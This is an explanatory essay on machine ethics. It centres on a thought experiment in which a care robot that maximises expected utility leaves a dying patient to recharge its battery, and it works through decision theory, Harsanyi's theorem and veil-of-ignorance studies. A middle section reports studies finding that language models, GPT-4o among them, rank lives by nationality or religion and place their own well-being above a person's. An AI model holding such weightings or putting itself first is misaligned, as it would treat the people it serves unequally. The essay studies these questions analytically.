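# When maximising expected utility leads to morally unacceptable choices: the robot that leaves a patient to recharge, and related cases

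## What is the case of the robot that leaves a patient to recharge?

The recharge case is a thought experiment in machine ethics, the study of moral constraints that engineers can build into autonomous machines. A care robot in a hospital is with a patient who needs resuscitation. Its battery has enough power to resuscitate the patient, but not to drive back to its charging station afterwards. Other patients will probably need resuscitation later, and the robot cannot help them if it is stranded with an empty battery. If those later emergencies are likely enough, a robot that maximises expected utility, the standard rule in decision theory, leaves the patient and goes to recharge.

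The case comes from *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* by Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), researchers in computer science and philosophy at Saarland University. They describe it in a few sentences, only to show that a designer cannot make a robot behave acceptably just by adjusting the values it maximises, and that the robot therefore needs explicit rules as well. The case also raises the larger question of whether maximising expected utility is the right way to make such choices at all.

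### Expected utility and related terms

Expected utility is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an option *a* with possible outcomes *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on, the formula is:

EU(*a*) = P(*o*₁ | *a*) × U(*o*₁) + P(*o*₂ | *a*) × U(*o*₂) + …

Here P(*o*₁ | *a*) is the probability of the first outcome if the agent takes option *a*, and U(*o*₁) is the value of that outcome. An agent maximises expected utility if it calculates this sum for every option and takes the option with the highest total.

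Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has two calls and can answer only one. The first caller certainly needs medicine, and the designers have given that task a value of 8. The second caller has a 0.9 probability of wanting a glass of water, a task worth 1, and a 0.1 probability of needing resuscitation, a task worth 100. The expected utility of answering the second call is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, so the robot should answer it, although it will most likely end up fetching water. If the probability of an emergency were only 0.05, the expected utility would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, and the robot should bring the medicine instead.

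The values 8, 1 and 100 make up a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the purposes of the decision. In decision theory, these numbers usually represent the preferences of the agent who is choosing. *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005), an early proposal for a moral household robot, introduces them in this way. Somebody has to write the numbers for a robot, and the formula doesn't require them to reflect moral value. A gambler who cares only about money can maximise expected utility, and so can a delivery robot whose designers reward only speed.

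The numbers have moral significance when they measure how well people fare, and a designer must then decide how to treat outcomes that affect several people. The usual answer is to aggregate, which means combining gains and losses to different people into one total, so that the interests of many can outweigh those of one. A designer who values one rescue at 100 and two rescues at 200 has aggregated. Utilitarianism, the moral theory Cloos draws on, aggregates across everybody. On his account, someone who followed the theory literally as a procedure would list the available actions, work out how each would affect every person, add up the results and pick the action with the largest sum.

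The expected utility calculation in the recharge case adds in two ways. It adds across possible outcomes, because the later emergencies are uncertain, and across people, because the later patients are different people from the patient in the room. One can accept either kind of sum and reject the other, and the objections to them are different.

The last term is the Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For a hospital robot, a state might record where the robot is, how much power it has and which requests are waiting. Each action takes the robot to other states with certain probabilities, and those states bring rewards or penalties. A solution is a policy, which specifies an action for every state the robot could enter. Cloos uses this model because a calculation for a single decision gives the wrong answer when the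 result depends on later decisions. He also distinguishes a state's reward, which is the short-term value of being in it, from its utility, which accounts for all the states likely to follow. Being at a charging station has no value in itself, but a full battery is valuable for what it lets the robot do afterwards. A calculation would send the robot away from a dying patient to recharge only if it included that later value.

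### From a household robot to a hospital

Cloos's robot, the Utilibot, was a design on paper. It would mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen counter while monitoring the health of the person it lived with. A wearable monitor would send it the person's vital signs, and in an emergency the robot would call an ambulance and administer oxygen. Its utility scale ran from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs, and a high fever of 104°F might score −800. The robot's calculations also covered chores such as mopping, since a wet floor raises the probability of a fall.

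The first version of Cloos's Utilibot would serve only one person, so it would weigh the chances of different outcomes without adding up utility across people. A second person entered in version 3.0, for which Cloos thought the robot would need additional tools from game theory. He also wanted the first version never to miss, through inaction, an opportunity to preserve life. With one user, this requirement will seldom conflict with maximising expected utility, because a robot that lets its only user die has nobody left to save later. The two can conflict when several patients depend on a robot with one battery.

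The Saarbrücken group took up a robot with several patients more than a decade later. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2018) presented a medical care robot as a toy example in *From Machine Ethics to Machine Explainability and Back*, at a symposium on artificial intelligence and mathematics in Florida in January 2018. Their main claim was that even verified moral behaviour does not give people good reason to trust a machine unless the machine can also explain its decisions. The 2019 paper, which began as a workshop contribution in 2018, develops the example and contains the recharge case. Speith's doctoral thesis, *Building Bridges for Better Machines* (2023), returns to the same hospital and specifies many of the quantities.

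### The hospital and its two options

The robot looks after up to three patients, each in a separate room (R1, R2 or R3). Hallways connect the rooms to one another and to a charging station. Travelling one unit of distance uses one unit of energy. Once the robot starts charging, it cannot stop and return to the patients until its battery is full.

Patients call the robot by sending requests. Each request is for a task, which may be anything from fetching water to resuscitation, and each task has a priority. The system withholds that priority from the robot because, Baum and colleagues reason, patients who could announce how urgent their needs were might be tempted to claim the highest priority every time. The robot instead has probabilities for the tasks a request might involve, and Baum and colleagues stipulate that these are well founded. Apart from the hidden tasks, the robot has more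 or less complete information, including its own position and battery level, so poor data or badly calibrated probabilities cannot explain what goes wrong.

Speith gives the tasks definite costs:

| Task | Priority | Energy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy up | low | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Fetch water | low, medium or high | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch a human | low, medium or high | 1 | 3 |
| Give medicine | low or medium | 1 | 1 |
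| Resuscitate | high | 5 | 1 |

Resuscitation always has top priority, and no task uses more power. A robot in R1 with exactly five units left could resuscitate the patient there but would then have no power left for the hallway.

At each decision the robot has just two options. It can answer the request, or it can charge. To choose between them, Baum and colleagues use the expected-utility formula in a form suited to incomplete information:

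EU(φ | θ) = Σ Outcome(θ, φ, ω) × U(ω)

The symbol φ stands for an option, θ for the information that the robot has, and ω for a complete state of the world that the option might lead to. The term Outcome(θ, φ, ω) is the probability of ending up in that state. It covers uncertainty both about which tasks lie behind the requests and about how the world will respond to the robot's actions. The sum runs over all possible states, and the robot takes the option with the highest sum.

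Read literally, this formula covers only the states that a single action leads to. A state with a full battery and a dead patient would then be unlikely to score higher than one with an empty battery and a living patient, unless its score already includes the later rescues that a full battery makes possible. Baum and colleagues clearly intend to count later consequences, since they describe the aim as a plan that serves the most requests, and the best rewarded ones, over the longest possible time, and they treat the problem as a Markov decision problem.

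Now the robot is in room R1, and the task there is a resuscitation. This time nothing about the task is hidden. The robot has enough charge to carry it out, but not to get back to the charging station afterwards. With high enough certainty, other urgent tasks will follow, perhaps further resuscitations, and the robot will miss them if it spends its battery in R1. The paper gives no figures, but it correctly notes that the details can easily be chosen so that charging has the higher expected utility. More emergencies, or more likely ones, raise the expected utility of charging without changing the value of the rescue in R1.

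The case omits much that a real hospital would have. It mentions no nurse who could take over in R1 and nobody who could bring the stranded robot a charger. It also includes no third option, such as raising the alarm on the way out. Such omissions are normal in a thought experiment, since an easy solution would remove the conflict the case is meant to isolate. But they limit how directly a verdict about the case applies to a real ward.

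The robot leaves the patient to save other patients, not to preserve itself. Their lives depend on a charged robot, and the battery matters only because of them. Baum and colleagues deal with a selfish robot before they come to the recharge case. Designers might penalise the robot for running out of power, and if the penalty were too large, it would save its battery at a patient's expense. They can fix this by setting the reward for rescuing a person above the penalty for an empty battery. The recharge case arises even after that correction. Increasing the reward for each rescue does not help either, because it raises the value of the later rescues along with that of the present one.

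### Two conclusions

Baum and colleagues draw two conclusions from the case, and they need separating.

The first conclusion is about what the robot does in room R1. According to the paper, "at least some ethicists" would agree that the robot ought not to recharge now and should give preference to the life at stake at the moment of decision. The paper does not name these ethicists or argue for their view, and it allows that others will disagree. As the paper presents it, the first conclusion is an intuition that some people share, and how convincing it is depends on whether anyone can find a good reason for it.

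The second conclusion is about what engineers should build. The authors suggest that even an ethicist who thinks leaving is right would probably agree that nobody should build a robot that leaves. Their main reason is that people would not come to trust a robot they had seen head for its charging station while a patient needed resuscitation. They consider trust important because, without it, even autonomous systems that do a great deal of good may never come into use. The claim that people who saw the robot leave would distrust it is a prediction about human psychology, and the paper offers no data for it. Experiments on how people judge machines that make such choices are directly relevant.

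In a related scene in Speith's thesis, a care robot in an intensive care unit turns away from a patient who is about to die, and onlookers begin to doubt its capacity for moral reasoning. The robot then explains that it did not have enough charge to help and called the doctor instead. Speith expects this explanation to make the onlookers more accepting. The robot in room R1 could not give the same explanation, because it had enough power to help. An accurate explanation would be that it was saving the power for patients whose emergencies had not yet happened.

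Either conclusion could be true without the other. If leaving the patient is wrong, it is wrong even when nobody sees it and the hospital loses no one's trust. But building robots that leave patients may be unwise even if leaving is right, just as a surgeon's correct decision can still ruin a hospital's reputation. Utilitarians have long been able to accept this second position. Cloos notes that most of them treat the principle of utility as a criterion of right action and do not require anyone to use it as a procedure for making decisions.

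The two conclusions also differ in how strongly they count against maximising expected utility. A loss of trust is a bad consequence, and a utility function can include it. Baum and colleagues recognise that a machine that was a full moral agent and accepted consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes alone, would consider how its decisions affect people's trust. They answer that present machines are not such agents and that consequentialism is not common sense. That is a fair reason for not leaving the matter to the machine, but the trust argument alone still counts only against a utility function that leaves trust out. They need the first conclusion to object to maximising as such, and they have argued least for that one.

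They assume, without claiming to have settled the matter, that overall the robot ought not to weigh lives in this way. From this they argue that it needs explicit constraints, which they supply with a "deontic filter" that removes impermissible options before the robot compares expected utilities.

The paper claims that maximising overall utility can plausibly be the wrong thing for the robot to do "for any assignment of utilities", which goes much further than the rest of its argument. This could mean that, whatever utilities the designers choose, someone can describe a situation in which those utilities lead to the wrong action. It could also mean that no choice of utilities would keep the robot in room R1. This second, stronger reading is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark shortly before that, by adjusting the utilities, a designer can "effectively even enforce specific decisions".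 For instance, a designer might attach a penalty to abandoning a patient so large that no likely number of later rescues could outweigh it. A later section tests the claim against particular utility functions and considers whether such a penalty would make maximising expected utility acceptable or only hide a fixed rule inside the numbers.

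## Why does the calculation tell the robot to leave?

The robot leaves because the later patients together count for more in its expected utility calculation than the patient in R1 does. A numerical example shows how large the difference can be and which changes would keep the robot in the room.

### A worked example

These figures are invented. Saving a life adds 100 to the utility, and a flat battery subtracts 20. Each resuscitation the robot attempts succeeds with probability 0.9. Two emergencies may come up later, each with probability 0.7, and a fully charged robot can attend to both. If the robot treats the patient in R1, it will be stranded and unable to attend to either.

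EU(treat) = 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70

EU(charge) = 2 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 = 126

Charging has an expected utility 56 higher than treating. Scoring deaths at zero doesn't change the result, though it may look callous. If a designer scored each death at −100 and each survival at 0, treating would get −170 and charging −114, which is still a difference of 56.

The two later emergencies affect the result only through their expected number, *n*, which here is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. Charging is worth 90*n*, which exceeds the value of treating the patient when *n* is above 7/9, or about 0.78. When *n* is between 0.78 and 1, charging is expected to save fewer lives than staying, but the robot still leaves because of the penalty for a flat battery.

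Raising the value of a life corrects that fault and does nothing else. If a life is worth *V*, a flat battery costs *c* and a rescue succeeds with probability *p*, charging wins when

*n* > 1 − *c* / (*pV*)

As *V* grows, the right-hand side approaches 1 and never passes it.

| Value of a life | Charging wins when *n* exceeds | Treating, with *n* = 1.4 | Charging, with *n* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
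| 100 | 0.78 | 70 | 126 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 160 | 252 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 880 | 1,260 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 8,980 | 12,600 |

With 1.4 emergencies to come, a higher value for each life only increases the lead of charging.

Discounting the later rescues can reverse the result, but only if the discount is steep. If a later rescue counts for a fraction *d* of a present one, charging is worth 126*d*, which falls below 70 only when *d* is less than 5/9, or about 0.56. The designer would have to hold that a life saved this afternoon is worth little more than half a life saved now. An ordinary financial discount of a few per cent a year would make almost no difference within a day. Doubt about whether the later rescues would succeed is a better reason for counting them less, but with the other figures unchanged, the robot stays only if its chance of success in each later emergency is below one half.

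If the emergencies are independent, the robot is more likely to save at least one patient by treating the patient in R1 than by charging. Treatment has a 0.9 chance of success. Charging gives the robot a 0.63 chance of saving each of the two later patients, and so a 0.86 chance of saving at least one. Charging still saves more patients on average because there is a 0.40 chance that it saves both.

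### Five assumptions behind the verdict

That last comparison isolates the first assumption, the use of expected utility. A robot that maximised its chance of saving at least one person would stay in R1 rather than leave, even with the same probabilities. Such a rule has obvious drawbacks, since it assigns no value to saving a second life.

The calculation also adds gains and losses across people. Without the penalty for a flat battery, charging wins only if the expected number of later emergencies is greater than one, so at least two must be possible. The verdict then depends on combining those later patients' claims. Each of them gains a 0.63 chance of rescue if the robot charges, while the patient in R1 loses a 0.9 chance, so a robot that compared people one against one would stay.

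The calculation also assumes that present and future patients have equal weight. The patient in R1 is an identified person whose emergency is happening now. The later patients are statistical people, since their emergencies lie in the future and nobody yet knows which of them will have one. The calculation multiplies by 0.7 to account for the uncertainty but gives the difference between the patients no further weight.

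The calculation also gives no special weight to what the agent itself does. The patient in R1 would die because the robot walked away, whereas a later patient would die because the robot was stuck in a hallway with an empty battery. Many people see the first death as something the robot does to a patient and the second as a misfortune it could not prevent. The calculation counts each as a life not saved, unless designers add a penalty for abandonment.

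Finally, the calculation depends only on outcomes. The utility function of Baum and colleagues scores states of the world, so two histories that end in the same state get the same score. A promise to the patient in R1 would not affect the score unless the state recorded it. But designers choose what a state records, and if they may include anything, even who abandoned whom, the restriction to outcomes excludes very little.

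Dropping any one of the first four assumptions can be enough to keep the robot in R1. Only the first, the expected-utility form, comes from decision theory, and the standard argument for it does not support the other four.

### What the axioms require

The standard argument is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Both of the robot's options are lotteries in this sense. The theorem has four axioms:

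- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for it as having B for certain.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does so after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

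An agent whose preferences satisfy all four behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, though it need not calculate anything. The theorem guarantees only that such a function exists and that it is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. This is why rescoring deaths at −100 changed nothing in the example.

The proof derives utilities from the agent's preferences. It gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. For any outcome in between, there is a gamble between the best and the worst that the agent finds equally good, and the outcome's utility is that gamble's probability of the best outcome. Suppose the worst outcome is that nobody survives and the best is that two patients do. If a robot is indifferent between saving one patient for certain and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of saving two and a 0.4 chance of saving none, then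 saving one has a utility of 0.6. The axioms would also allow 0.5 or 0.99.

So the axioms require the robot's preferences to be consistent but don't determine what it values. A robot that scored the patient in R1 at 200 and every later patient at 100 would satisfy them, and it would stay, because staying would have an expected utility of 160 and leaving 126. A robot that preferred its patients dead would satisfy them too. The axioms therefore don't show that the robot in the recharge case would be irrational to stay, since they don't require it to add lives together or to weigh present and future patients equally.

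They do exclude one natural response to the case, which is to give the present patient absolute priority. Consider three outcomes:

- A: the robot saves the patient in R1 and nobody else.
- B: the patient in R1 dies and the robot saves ten others.
- C: everybody dies.

With absolute priority for R1, the robot prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, but no such probability exists. Any chance of A, however small, gives the patient in R1 some hope, so the robot prefers the gamble to B. If the chance of A is zero, the gamble is just C, which is worse than B. The robot is therefore never indifferent between the gamble and B, and no utility function with ordinary numbers can represent its preferences.

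Breaking the continuity axiom is probably less serious than breaking the others. An agent with circular preferences can end up paying for a series of swaps that returns it to where it began, and theorists often defend the other axioms with arguments of this kind. They usually defend continuity as a way of setting aside infinite or strictly ranked values. A robot with absolute priorities could still choose in an orderly way by using two scores, with the second only breaking ties in the first. The more serious problem is that it would have to prefer a one-in-a-million chance of reviving the patient in R1 to the certain rescue of ten others. Most people who want the robot to stay would not go that far, but if the patient has any finite weight, there is again some number of expected emergencies at which the robot leaves. If the patient in R1 counted ten times as much as anyone else, the robot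 in the worked example would still leave once it expected about 9.8 later emergencies.

### What Harsanyi's theorem adds

Since the axioms don't tell an agent to add the interests of different people, a utilitarian needs another argument for doing so. The economist John Harsanyi offered one in 1955. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that there was little argument for it before then. She notes that Jeremy Bentham told readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act for each person, but never justified summing.

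Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem takes a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries. Each person has a ranking of the lotteries by how good they are for that person, and there is also an overall ranking. The theorem has three conditions. Every individual ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. The overall ranking satisfies them as well. And the overall ranking respects unanimity, a requirement that economists call the Pareto principle: if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Given these conditions, the overall value of an outcome *x* must have the form

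*W*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *b*

where *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the *a*'s are positive weights and *b* is a constant.

According to the theorem, every rule that satisfies the expected-utility axioms but is not a weighted sum of individual utilities conflicts with unanimity in some case. Suppose a designer dislikes inequality and scores each outcome by the utility of whoever is worse off. The robot can toss a coin to decide which of two patients to cure completely, for a utility of 1, while the other dies, for a utility of 0, or it can give both a partial treatment worth 0.4 each. The coin toss is better for both patients, because it gives each an expected utility of 0.5. But somebody dies however the coin lands, so the designer's rule scores the toss at 0 and the partial treatment at 0.4, ranking the option that is worse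 for everyone higher. Allowing slight violations of unanimity makes little difference. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that an overall ranking that violates the Pareto principle only slightly is still close to a weighted sum.

An opponent of aggregation must therefore reject one of the three conditions, not just find the addition of lives distasteful. Several philosophers and economists have done so, including Peter Diamond, who questioned in 1967 whether an overall ranking ought to obey the expected-utility axioms.

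In his second argument, the Impartial Observer Theorem, Harsanyi considered what a rational person would choose if they had an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in the group. Suppose that the two later emergencies in the worked example happen to the patients in R2 and R3. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three patients has a 0.30 chance of being rescued if the robot stays and a 0.42 chance if it leaves. On Harsanyi's view, the choice this person would make out of self-interest is also the moral one, so the robot should leave. John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment to argue for a different rule, based on the worst-off position.

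### The dispute with Sen and Weymark

Amartya Sen and later John Weymark accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supported utilitarianism. The theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent how a person's prospects compare when there is risk, and these may differ from the well-being that utilitarians want to add up. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls this "the standard objection".

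An invented case shows how von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and well-being could differ. For a certain patient, surviving with a disability is exactly as good a prospect as a gamble with a 0.8 chance of full recovery and a 0.2 chance of death. On a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full recovery, the disabled life then has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of 0.8. Sen would ask whether it contains 80 per cent of the well-being of a full recovery. Perhaps it contains 60 per cent, and the ranking of the gamble also reflects a proper caution about risking death. A hospital must then choose between curing two such patients while a third dies and keeping all three alive with the disability. Harsanyi's sum of utilities favours keeping all three alive, by 2.4 to 2.0, but a sum of well-being, with 0.6 for the disabled life, favours the two cures, by 2.0 to 1.8.

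Harsanyi never seems to have seen the force of this objection. He replied that Sen was proposing to act as a utilitarian while using words that disguised the fact, which he called a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi was closer to the truth than his critics allowed. In her view, earlier utilitarians could say that one life was better than another, but they had not settled exactly which numerical scale of well-being they meant, so their claims did not fix how many times larger one improvement was than another. If she is right, Harsanyi could not have confused utility with a definite quantity they already had in mind, and he was entitled to propose one and then ask whether utilitarianism was true of it.

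Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi by another route. They start with a utilitarian ranking of risk-free options and assume that it can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets the theorem's conditions. They prove that any observer who obeys those conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. A follower of Sen could reject the assumption about lotteries, on which the result largely depends. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still finds their proposal lacking on normative grounds. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) describes a setting in which von Neumann–Morgenstern utility coincides with a rival measure of utility, and treats this as a sign that at least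 one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it appears.

This dispute mostly doesn't affect the recharge case, because each patient either survives or dies. With only two outcomes, any two scales that rank survival above death agree once they share a zero and a unit. The dispute would matter if the robot could also leave patients with lasting injuries, because the value of such an intermediate outcome could differ between scales.

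A second objection does apply here, and Greaves accepts it. The theorem yields a weighted sum but requires only that the weights be positive. Each person's utility scale has its own arbitrary unit, so the theorem cannot show that a life in R1 and a life in R2 count equally. It permits a weight of 2 for the first patient and 1 for everyone else, and with those weights the robot stays. Equal weighting needs a further principle, such as that swapping two people's positions should never change the overall ranking. Most people would accept such a principle for patients who differ only in their names. The recharge case raises the question of whether it still holds when one patient is dying in front of the robot and the others are well for now.

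### Consistent preferences with disturbing values

Systematic preferences can rest on indefensible weights for different outcomes, and contested evidence suggests that this has happened in language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also reversed the order of the options.

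They then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome a bell-shaped distribution of utilities with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts the standardised gap between the two means into a probability. If one set of means and variances predicts choices that played no part in fitting them, the model's answers are close to what a single noisy ranking would produce. The fit improved with the size of the models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle in which the model preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble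 at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied both the number of people and the group they belonged to. For each group they fitted the curve U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, where *N* is the number of people, and then calculated how many people from one group had the same utility as a given number from another. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, one Japanese life had roughly the same utility as ten American lives, and one atheist life roughly the same as ten Christian lives. The model's own well-being also ranked above that of a middle-class American. The logarithmic curve is itself odd, because going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred, whereas a utilitarian would count every life the same.

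None of this violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but it would lead the robot to make consistent choices that no hospital could defend. If we use the ratio of ten as a fixed weight in the worked example, a robot with a Japanese patient in R1 and two American patients down the hall would stay, because staying has an expected utility of 70 and leaving 12.6. If the nationalities were exchanged, it would leave, because leaving would have an expected utility of 126 and staying −11.

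Whether GPT-4o really has such preferences is much less certain. Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, wording, punctuation and option labels, and the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. But this mainly shows that outcomes keep their relative positions, and the ratios between lives could still change a good deal. The question is also ambiguous, because it describes one group being saved without specifying what happens to the other.

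*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of nationalities but added an option to express indifference, and GPT-4o then valued the lives equally. Mazeika and colleagues had argued that models express indifference by always picking the same letter, which becomes an even split when the options are reversed. That accounts for complete indifference, but a forced choice can still turn a slight leaning into a regular preference, which the fitted curves can then turn into a large ratio. In other tests on five models, Khan and colleagues found that reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted survey answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

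Later work disagrees even about whether the models' preferences are consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that single rankings of religions, animals, countries and policies correctly predicted an average of 94 per cent of held-out choices by seven newer models. Its title, however, indicates a gap between these fitted utilities and the models' behaviour. An earlier result from Mazeika and colleagues also suggests a gap. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models gave their own highest-utility answer only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

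Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, directly tested whether a model's choices come from a single noisy ranking. If random noise were the only source of inconsistency, a model that usually chose A over B and B over C would choose A over C at least as often as it made each of those choices. Seven open-weight models broke this rule on nearly every task by more than chance would explain. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b sacrificed a male athlete to save a male executive, and the executive to save an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman to save the athlete.

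The two findings are compatible, because a ranking can predict most choices and still miss a pattern like that. The studies also used different materials, and most of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested are fairly small, which matters if consistency grows with size. Their explanation is that a model's answers mix several orderings, each consistent in itself, much as a vote among people with consistent opinions can produce a cycle. They mention other possible causes of such cycles but focus on this one. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from one, for Google's Gemma 4 31B, to almost five, for DeepSeek-R1 14B. If this explanation is right, a single table of exchange rates averages over orderings that disagree about whose life to save, and a user who asks once gets an answer from only one of them.

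## Would it be wrong to leave the patient?

The axioms of decision theory don't settle whether leaving the patient is wrong, and Baum and colleagues report only an intuition that it is. There is a good argument for leaving, which depends on what each patient would have wanted before anyone fell ill, not on adding up lives.

### The argument from prior agreement

Suppose the three patients in the worked example meet on the day they arrive and must choose a rule for the robot. They know that one of them will soon need resuscitation and that each of the other two will then have a 0.7 chance of needing it later. All three are equally likely to be first.

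If the robot always treats the first patient, each of them has a one-in-three chance of being that patient, who dies only if the resuscitation fails. Each also has a two-in-three chance of being one of the others, whom a stranded robot cannot help:

Risk of death (treat first) = 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.50

If the robot recharges, the first patient dies, and a later patient dies only if an emergency occurs and the resuscitation fails:

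Risk of death (recharge) = 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.38

Every patient's chance of living is 12 percentage points higher under the second rule, so even a completely selfish patient would vote for it. When one of them is later dying in R1, the hospital can say that it followed the rule that gave that patient the best chance of living.

The argument relies on ex ante Pareto, a version of the unanimity condition in Harsanyi's theorem that uses people's prospects before the outcome is known. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, the philosopher Caspar Hare (2016) defends the idea by arguing that it is fine to act in someone's expected interests when dealing with that person alone, and that many such dealings can make up a single dealing with a group. Harsanyi's impartial observer prefers recharging for the same arithmetical reason.

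However, the patients agree only if they face similar risks. Suppose one of them knows they have a weak heart. With the other figures unchanged, recharging stops being in a patient's interest once their chance of falling ill first exceeds about 0.41. If the weak heart puts this patient above that threshold, they would vote for treating whoever falls ill first, and the choice would no longer be unanimous. Asking the patients to ignore what they know about their own health, as Harsanyi's observer does, could restore unanimity. But the hospital could then no longer say that the rule served this patient's actual interests. It would have to defend the rule as impartial instead.

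Nobody in the recharge case has agreed to anything, either. A person who would have accepted a bet on good terms doesn't owe the stake if nobody offered the bet. Defenders of the argument can reply that they are identifying a reasonable rule, not holding patients to an agreement. But a hospital that explained the rule to patients on arrival and obtained their consent could justify following it better than one that only assumed they would have consented.

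### Experiments with the veil of ignorance

Philosophers call this kind of imagined position a veil of ignorance, after John Rawls's thought experiment about people who choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants to test whether imagining such a position changes people's moral judgements.

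In the basic design, participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the people in a dilemma, and stated what they would selfishly want the decision-maker to do. They then gave a moral judgement on the ordinary version of the same dilemma. A control group judged only the ordinary version.

In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person off a footbridge into its path. Behind the veil, a participant has a five-in-six chance of living if the person is pushed and a one-in-six chance otherwise. Few people normally approve of pushing, but participants who had done the exercise were more likely to approve than the control group. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts in a medical dilemma, a policy decision about self-driving cars and a real donation decision. Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) describes the donation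 decision as a choice between giving $200 to a charity in India that could cure two people of blindness and giving it to an American charity.

One experiment with 735 participants suggests that impartiality, and not only thinking about numbers, causes at least part of the shift towards utilitarian answers. Participants considered a self-driving car that could swerve into a wall, killing its passenger, to spare nine pedestrians. Those behind the veil imagined having a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger. The control group imagined having a nine-in-ten chance, so they had to handle the same probabilities and imagine the same positions, but without an equal chance of being each person. The veil group still gave more utilitarian answers than the control group.

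Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that these results support consequentialist approaches to ethics, but the support is limited. The exercise gives participants equal odds of being anyone affected and asks for a selfish choice, so a self-interested person will usually favour the larger group. The experiments show that people carry some of that answer over into their moral judgements. They cannot show that people should, because opponents of aggregation deny that morality is a matter of choosing as if one might be anybody. In the footbridge and car dilemmas, the larger group was also already in danger, so participants didn't have to give up a dying person for patients who might never fall ill.

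### The claim of an identified person

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the distinction between identified and statistical people in 1968. He imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, and predicted that strangers would send her a great deal of money. But he thought few would give anything if told that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would deteriorate and preventable deaths would rise slightly. In a real case from 1987, the public sent $700,000 to the family of Jessica McClure, a child who had fallen into a well in Texas (Daniels, 2012, *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*).

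In *Bentham in a box*, the medical ethicist Albert Jonsen (1986) coined the term "rule of rescue" for the imperative people feel to save identifiable individuals from avoidable death. He contrasted this impulse with health planners' methods for deciding which treatments to fund. He regarded those methods as a copy of Bentham's calculus of good and bad effects. A planner who follows the rule will sometimes pay for one dramatic rescue with money that could have saved more lives elsewhere.

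The rule plausibly describes how people react, but it is less clear whether it identifies a duty. In *The rule of rescue*, McKie and Richardson (2003) ask whether duty or sympathy motivates it, and they list a "shock-horror response" to leaving someone to die among its features. In *The normative significance of identifiability*, Tomasz Żuradzki (2018) reviews experiments in which people gave more when someone had already selected the recipients than when the selection was still to come, even though they knew nothing about the recipients and never would. It is hard to think of a moral reason for giving more to an unknown person because a lottery has already taken place.

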